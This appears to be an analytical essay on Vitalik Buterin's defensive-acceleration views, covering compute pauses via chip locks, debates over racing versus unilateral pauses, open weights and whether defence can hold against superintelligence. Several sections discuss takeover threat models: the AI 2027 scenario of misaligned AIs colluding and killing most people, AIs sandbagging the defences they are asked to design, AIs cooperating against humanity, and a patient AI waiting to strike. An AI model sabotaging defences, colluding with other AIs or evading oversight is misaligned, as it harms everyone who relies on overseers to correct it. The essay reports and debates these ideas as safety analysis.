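Better algorithms would gradually undo this, because they get the same performance from less computing. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, algorithms would cancel a 10-fold cut in about 27 months and a 100-fold cut in about 53. If the computing needed halved every five months, the 10-fold cut would be gone in 17 months, before a two-year pause ended. AI now does a growing share of AI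 research, which makes the faster rate more likely, but a pause would also deprive researchers of the computing they need for experiments.

The growth rate matters even more for when a pause becomes possible. If every industrial AI chip made from January 2027 had the lock, older chips would still make up half the world's capacity after seven months, a tenth after 23 months and a hundredth after nearly four years. The signatories couldn't cut that capacity by even 90% until about the end of 2028. If superintelligence were three years away, governments would need to agree on the scheme and get the chips into production within roughly a year, a timeline that seems very optimistic.

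Restarting would be dangerous too. If chip factories kept working during a two-year pause, computing capacity would grow about 11-fold while algorithms improved 8-fold, and the first new signatures would make all of those gains usable at once. The bodies could make the increase more gradual by signing for one week in ten, then one in five, and so on. Buterin accepts that the pause is a stopgap, since he expects that in five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer today.

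Work on real chips has concentrated on the easier problem of locating them. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than 300 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, built optional location software for its customers that year, but it rejected kill switches after China's internet regulator questioned it about possible back doors. The Chinese government would see a lock imposed by American law as an American weapon. This supports Buterin's proposal for international signatories, but it also makes agreement on them doubtful.

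Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists further possible measures, including hardware that can run models but can't train them. Such hardware would let hospitals keep working through a pause but wouldn't stop a dangerous model that somebody had already trained. He also lists tracking sales of consumer computing, which Buterin wants to avoid.

The proposals closest to becoming law rely on national governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for government power to block risky training and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That wait is much shorter than Buterin's one to two years.

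### The race to be the careful one

Buterin objects that export controls rest on the assumption that "we trust our side, but not the other side". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took that assumption further, arguing that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then in effect force China to accept limits on its computing. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with the dangers of the winner dominating everyone else. If limits are necessary, he would rather they applied to everyone equally.

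In autumn 2026 he made a similar argument against one of his heroes, the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander's essay "Against SURA" attacked the view that people who fear AI should "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition, under which safety-minded companies must stop even if their rivals race on, their employees must quit even if they work on safety, and safety-minded countries must restrict AI even if others don't.

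Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. But he doubts that it will happen, and thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. In Buterin's summary of that plan, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, and put everything into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up. If the careful people all resign now, nobody will be in a position to do this. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds an economic reason: precautions are costly, and only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.)

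Decker also argues that we'll never know whether we have solved alignment, so a pause to solve it would never end. If so, a leader following Plan C would have no way to tell when its own pause had succeeded. It may also have little time to pause. The LessWrong user CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is following much the same plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month.

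Irving (2026) objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander argued against an unusually weak version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. This seems much better than surrender, since the company would risk only part of its lead to learn whether its rivals were willing to stop. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail, but expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C.

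Buterin replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which compares Plan C with a jingoistic post by an American entrepreneur and concludes that the two "amount to basically the exact same thing", since both rest on the claim that we are the good guys and so must get there first. Buterin uses one of Alexander's older ideas against him. Alexander had called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for everybody. Racing is symmetric because any company that believes in its own goodness can follow Plan C, and Buterin suspects that in an average conflict both sides have good reason to think they are right. He blames a shift in the Bay Area's AI scene from building large coalitions to trusting small ones, though he claims only medium confidence in all of this.

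Alexander's plan includes a pause and the entrepreneur's does not, so calling the plans identical is unfair to Alexander. But outsiders can't check whether a company will keep a promise to pause later, so they have to respond to the racing they can see. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin expects laboratories with the same plan to start treating one another as threats.

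Alexander answered that he also favours win-win bargains and puts a mutual pause first, but he rejects pressing the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. On 3 December, Pace (2026) offered different comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would presumably arrest the citizens as well.

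Pace's example depends on a government able to arrest everyone, and Alexander turns to Plan C because he doubts that a government will act in time. But Alexander's comparisons also leave out an important difference, which is that a superintelligence built by careful people might still kill everyone, whereas a stockpiled warhead doesn't launch itself.

The case for staying in the race depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is. Suppose a careless company's AI has a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, a global pause leaves a 5% chance, and the careful company's withdrawal would raise the odds of a pause from 10% to 20%. If the careful company's own AI carries a 20% risk, the total risk is 18.5% if it stays and 41% if it withdraws, which strongly supports Alexander's argument for staying. If its AI carries a 45% risk, the total is 41% either way. The company in Pace's last example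 is only "slightly smarter about safety", and with numbers like these there is little case for staying.

These calculations leave out Buterin's worry that, even if Plan C succeeds, one company would hold power that nobody could check. According to EconoTimes, he also worries that plans to share the wealth would mainly benefit the company's own country and give most people elsewhere no enforceable claim.

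### Open weights and divided weights

Buterin fears a single winner, which helps explain why he sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that release open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of these models. Critics call some of these laboratories "distillation attackers" for training on the answers of stronger closed models, but Buterin finds the label hard to take seriously. According to EconoTimes, he argues that publishing weights reduces the closed laboratories' advantage and gives more people defensive tools.

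AI companies already disagreed about open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes a July letter, organised by Nvidia, that opposed restrictions on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it had never sought a ban, but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) calls this a ban in effect. Whether it is one depends on the test. A capable open-weight model will nearly always fail if it has to show that its safeguards hold, because anyone who downloads it can train them away.

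That is also the main objection to open weights. A company with a closed model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, and Anthropic warns that such models could be used in cyberattacks and biological attacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argues that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. Buterin's argument is stronger for software, which defenders can patch, than for biology, where an attacker needs only one working pathogen and the defence may take months to manufacture.

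Open weights would also weaken the soft pause. The three bodies could stop industrial hardware, but people could keep running published models on the consumer machines that Buterin deliberately exempts. In his essay, he asks what he would propose if he were more worried about both superintelligence and open weights. The "transparent sandbox" that EconoTimes describes, in which different jurisdictions each physically hold part of a model's weights, seems to be part of his answer.

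One way to build such a sandbox would be to put the first third of the model's layers in Virginia, the next third in Frankfurt and the last in Singapore. Each token (a word or part of a word) would have to pass through all three sites before the model could start on the next. That would take about a quarter of a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about four minutes, though the operators could serve many users at once. Any host could stop the model by switching off its share, much as any signatory could stop the chips. The arrangement would not restrain a laboratory that kept all its model's weights in one building or had already published them.

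## Whether defence can hold against superintelligence

Buterin uses the term "polytheistic AI" for a world in which countries, companies and individuals all have capable AIs and none can dominate the rest. The hope is that a laboratory keeping a powerful model to itself would be less frightening if several rivals had models just as good. He told 80,000 Hours that, under any political theory based on human history, such a world would be better than one with a single central AI. But he doubts that it would last, partly because he has helped to run a small version of it.

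The computers that maintain Ethereum can run any of several programs, and the community tries to keep each program below half of the network, since a bug in a dominant one could disrupt the whole network. In *My techno-optimism* Buterin reports that the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%. The market didn't do this automatically; it took deliberate effort. Ethereum was also a favourable case, because its users all wanted the network to survive and could switch programs fairly easily. A company choosing an AI has little reason to pick the second best to preserve a balance of power. Buterin adds that once AIs are stronger than people, nobody will be able to restore that balance if it is lost.

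### How a small lead grows

Whether rivals stay roughly level depends on how their AIs improve. Suppose one laboratory's AI has a capability of 1.0 and another's has 0.9. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader will always be 1.11 times as capable. But a better AI may also speed up the research that improves it. Suppose that growth is proportional to the square of capability. An AI that starts at *x*₀ then has, at time *t*, a capability of

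*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀*t*)

At *t* = 0.9 the leader has reached 10 and the follower 4.7, a ratio of about 2.1. At *t* = 0.99 they have 100 and 8.3, a ratio of about 12. (The leader's capability becomes infinite at *t* = 1, so the formula must fail before then.)

The follower reaches every level 0.11 time units after the leader, but that delay matters far more near the end. So "six months behind" could describe either a serious competitor or a helpless one. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump. For example, the first laboratory to make a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100 could use it to make all the other discoveries first.

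### The argument over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes an American company called OpenBrain automating AI research and building superhuman AI within about two years. In one ending, the United States slows down and reaches something like utopia. In the other, it races China until the two countries' misaligned AIs strike a deal and build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

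Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects longer timelines but mostly doesn't dispute the scenario's dates. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains nearly godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and lamps in our buildings.

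Consensus-1 attacks with a dozen pathogens that spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin thinks constant genetic sequencing of the environment would probably detect them before the spray. He also estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission 4-fold, immediate warnings to infected people 3-fold and stronger immunity in the airways 1.5-fold, for a combined cut of 18-fold. That would just about stop measles, which infects roughly 12 to 18 people per case where nobody is immune. But Buterin's range for the total cut is 10-fold to 20-fold, and measles would still spread after a 10-fold cut. The 4-fold figure for air has some support. In Philadelphia schools in the 1940s, Wells and colleagues found that measles infected about 13% of susceptible pupils in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, against about 54% elsewhere. Later trials were less successful.

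Buterin accepts that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that these measures wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones. He argues that they could still deter an attack, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk losing it when the attack would probably fail in part.

On hacking, Buterin repeats his view that defenders eventually find all the flaws that matter, and argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code for the systems that keep us alive, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario supposes. On persuasion, he wants people to have loyal AIs on their own devices, so that a super-persuader faces a person helped by a slightly weaker AI. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and scams is an early example. Everyone would need such help eventually, but if the crisis comes within one election cycle,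 protecting politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough.

Defence can hold only if Consensus-1 doesn't already control the police and armies, can't disable every country's defences at once, and can't persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not be met, depending on whether governments buy everything from one supplier.

He still favours slowing superintelligence, alignment work (making AI pursue what people intend) and more openness from laboratories, and he wants defences that "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves. But he thinks hostility to open-weight models and racing to beat China both become riskier, because defence is hopeless when one actor gets far ahead. He doesn't conclude, though, that speeding up frontier AI is good as long as it is open source.

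### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin about open source and about the danger of betting everything on one dominant AI. But he thinks defence is sometimes impractical, which is why societies hunt murderers instead of putting everybody in body armour. He would prefer international control of AI development, and he thinks the most powerful AIs must themselves be trustworthy. In his scenario, nobody has learned to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people cannot be given loyal assistants. The leading companies have also bought, merged with or crushed their competitors. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in America and China.

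Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for the defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who researches rapid AI progress, answered that an AI would need years to build the physical means of a takeover, so six months might not matter. Davidson's answer seems right if the danger is a robot army, but much less so if it is an AI that has already won the government's trust.

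In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Abram Demski raised what is probably the strongest objection. By this point AIs would be designing the defences, and the best AIs would all belong to one alliance. If a certain vaccine or sensor would block their takeover, they could produce a poor version or not invent it at all. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their models by similar methods on similar data. His objection also answers Buterin's challenge about secure code, since 100 million copies might be able to write it but choose not to.

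Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences, ask the AI for its own 50, and treat a glaring omission as evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it, and that people would never agree on what the neglect meant. He conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and made defence a priority.

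Lukas Finnveden pointed out that even several independent AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide the proceeds. Davidson asked why none of them would instead betray the others to humans for a reward. Humans have courts and contracts to make their promises credible, whereas AIs plotting a coup would have little reason to trust each other. Finnveden thought that humans probably wouldn't offer enough, and that at some point they couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth. Davidson's argument gives Buterin's position some support, but it works only while people can understand the evidence an informer brings them.

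Buterin's argument requires at least two independent leaders, at least one AI near the frontier that really works for people, and enough time to put the defences it designs in place. Kokotajlo's bad ending requires the leaders to merge or collude, or the trustworthy AI to arrive too late.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly concerns how many developers are in the lead. Epoch AI's review of Mythos estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, longer than the three-month lead that Kokotajlo thinks would be fatal. But a model can be ahead of the trend without being that far ahead of every rival, and by October researchers were using an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP. If CA23's guess is right, Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month, well below Kokotajlo's threshold.

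The evidence on timing is less favourable to Buterin. AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which is the kind of feedback that widens leads in the growth example. This feedback also leaves less time to install filters and sensors.

None of this shows that the leading AIs would work for people rather than for one another, which is the assumption Demski and Finnveden doubt most. A close race between two untrustworthy AIs would produce the balance of power Buterin wants, but people would have no AI they could rely on to defend them.

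### Persuasion and the economics of size

AI may also favour attackers, or whoever owns the most of it, even if no AI is scheming. Wei Dai, whose 1998 proposal for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, has argued for both possibilities.

Wei Dai argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that it is easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. A personal AI can check whether a link leads to a fake bank, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a brilliant political argument changed its owner's mind for good reasons. Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that making that judgment may require us to understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, which could take decades. Buterin's loyal assistant would therefore help most against fraud and least against ideological persuasion, which a superintelligence would probably use if it wanted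 people to give up their defences.

Under Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. Its absence suggests a lack of incentives more than a technical barrier. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that an application gains from exploiting its users, so people need software whose maker profits from protecting them, much like a defence lawyer. He cited Rabby, a cryptocurrency wallet that simulates a payment and warns its owner before sending money to an unfamiliar address. But a wallet's customers know they could lose money, while someone who has been talked into a delusion is unlikely to look for software to talk them out of it.

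Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives an economic reason to expect concentration. Companies stop growing partly because their employees want different things and hide information from one another. Suppose a supplier can make a part for $100 but doesn't know whether a buyer values it at $130 or $200. The supplier may ask for $190, and a buyer who values the part at $130 will then refuse, although both would have gained from a price between $100 and $130. Copies of one AI with the same goals could tell each other the truth, so a company run by them could keep growing past the size at which a human-run company becomes unmanageable.

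Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found this persuasive but replied that laws already stop companies from gaining too much power, and that voters would want to keep those laws. He thought the greater danger was a government that its people could no longer control. Dai answered that countries which resisted concentration might fall behind those that didn't. Shah's reply is reasonable for peacetime, since a country can survive being somewhat less efficient, but military competition would be harder to resist. Dai's argument is especially difficult for d/acc because it applies even if alignment succeeds, since copies perfectly loyal to one owner would concentrate power very effectively.

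### Only one try

Most of the protections Buterin admires came after something had gone wrong. The first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it, so the defence would have to work the first time.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives an example of how experts can be wrong on the first attempt. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. Physicists had calculated several years earlier that such a bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire, and Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about the lithium and not about the atmosphere.

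Defenders can practise against ordinary epidemics and hackers, but their success rate there may be misleading. Stopping 95% of attacks is excellent if each failure is survivable, but if any failure would be fatal, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attacks would get through. An intelligent attacker could also watch how defenders respond and wait until it expected to win.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) offers a more hopeful view. Barak expects no single moment when dangerous AI arrives, and thinks safety will come from many layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea. If he is right, there should be smaller failures to learn from. Nielsen describes a mild one from 2016, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly learned racial slurs from Twitter users. The embarrassment encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways of preventing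 such behaviour. But early failures come disproportionately from careless or overconfident AIs, so fixing those failures may teach us little about a patient AI.

### Becoming the superintelligence

Buterin would be unhappy even with a stable balance among friendly AIs, because he expects humans to become their pets. When he asked people for an attractive future with superintelligence, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live comfortably for centuries but superintelligent Minds make all the important decisions. He also doesn't think humans could stay in charge by giving such Minds orders. He compares the situation to that of an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and who could probably talk the child into signing a release.

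Wiblin was less troubled by this. He had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what his parents were doing, and could imagine enjoying something similar again. *All Watched Over* (2026) takes a view closer to Buterin's. It compares an "AI parent" to a benevolent dictator and recalls the Californian hackers who hoped that small, cheap computers would free people from IBM's giant machines. Buterin said that people differ, but that many multimillionaires keep working when they could retire, which suggests that comfort isn't all they want.

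Buterin's alternative is for humans to become the superintelligence, starting with AI tools that need frequent human input. He described making a picture over some twenty rounds, erasing parts and asking the AI to redraw them. Brain-computer interfaces would later cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers and keep backups. He argues that human feedback at each step would make AI less likely to pursue plans nobody wants, and that this path would give ambitious engineers something to build, when the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop. He admits that the later steps may be irreversible, could favour the powerful and would let hardware read and write people's thoughts, so he wants open-source developers to lead.

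Wiblin objected that brain-computer interfaces would probably arrive too late, and that competition would remove the human anyway, just as nobody designing a fast aircraft would build it around a bird. Buterin replied that intelligence is harder to specify than flight, that humans evolved to handle complicated social situations, and that AI companies already build around the bird by training models on human writing. That training shows that people were useful in making AI, but not that a person adds anything once it is running. A person would also slow the AI down. Buterin supposes that a superintelligence might think a thousand times faster than we do, so waiting one second for a human would be like one of us waiting about 17 minutes. A faster connection to the brain wouldn't make the person think faster. Uploading might, but Buterin worries that competition among uploaded minds could eventually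 favour those with less and less consciousness.

Autonomous agents put even the first step in doubt. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin noted that the length of tasks AIs could do entirely on their own had been doubling about every seven months, which would make it about five times as long by the end of 2026. In his own May 2026 plan for secure software, AI writes code that people can barely read and a computer checks the proof. If an agent can do a job in one round, twenty rounds of correction are mainly an expense to a company. Tools that keep a person involved will probably need some other advantage, such as a law that makes users liable for what their agents do.

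### Fireproofing the world

Nielsen doubts that merging with AI would solve the underlying problem. It might help humans keep up, but it could also speed up the discovery of cheap ways to cause enormous harm, and he isn't sure whether the net effect would be good. He has a similar complaint about most alignment work. Anyone who understands biology well enough to design better gene therapies also understands a good deal about designing pathogens, and people can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. One research group did this to an open language model for a few hundred dollars, making it much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

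Nielsen compares a permanently safe, powerful AI to a match that can't start a fire. Societies changed building materials, wrote fire codes and installed alarms instead of making matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He calls the equivalent for AI "external alignment", and it is close to Buterin's armour for the sheep. He is more willing than Buterin to say that it needs surveillance, as fire safety does, but wants cryptography to limit what the watchers can learn. For example, a DNA supplier could screen an encrypted order for dangerous sequences without reading the rest. He admits that nobody yet knows how to do this for society as a whole.

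Companies invest in safety when a failure would quickly hurt their own business, which is partly why deaths per airline passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. Nielsen expects markets to be much worse at preventing AI harms that appear slowly or fall on third parties. He also thinks every new technology will raise this problem again, even for any beings that might succeed us.

The comparison with fire is persuasive for pathogens and other dangerous knowledge that many people could misuse. It works less well for an AI with its own aims, which, unlike a fire, could study the defences, look for gaps in them and offer to help design them. If AIs do most of the engineering, people will need some AIs they can trust before they can make the rest of the world safe, so external alignment can't replace aligning the AIs themselves.
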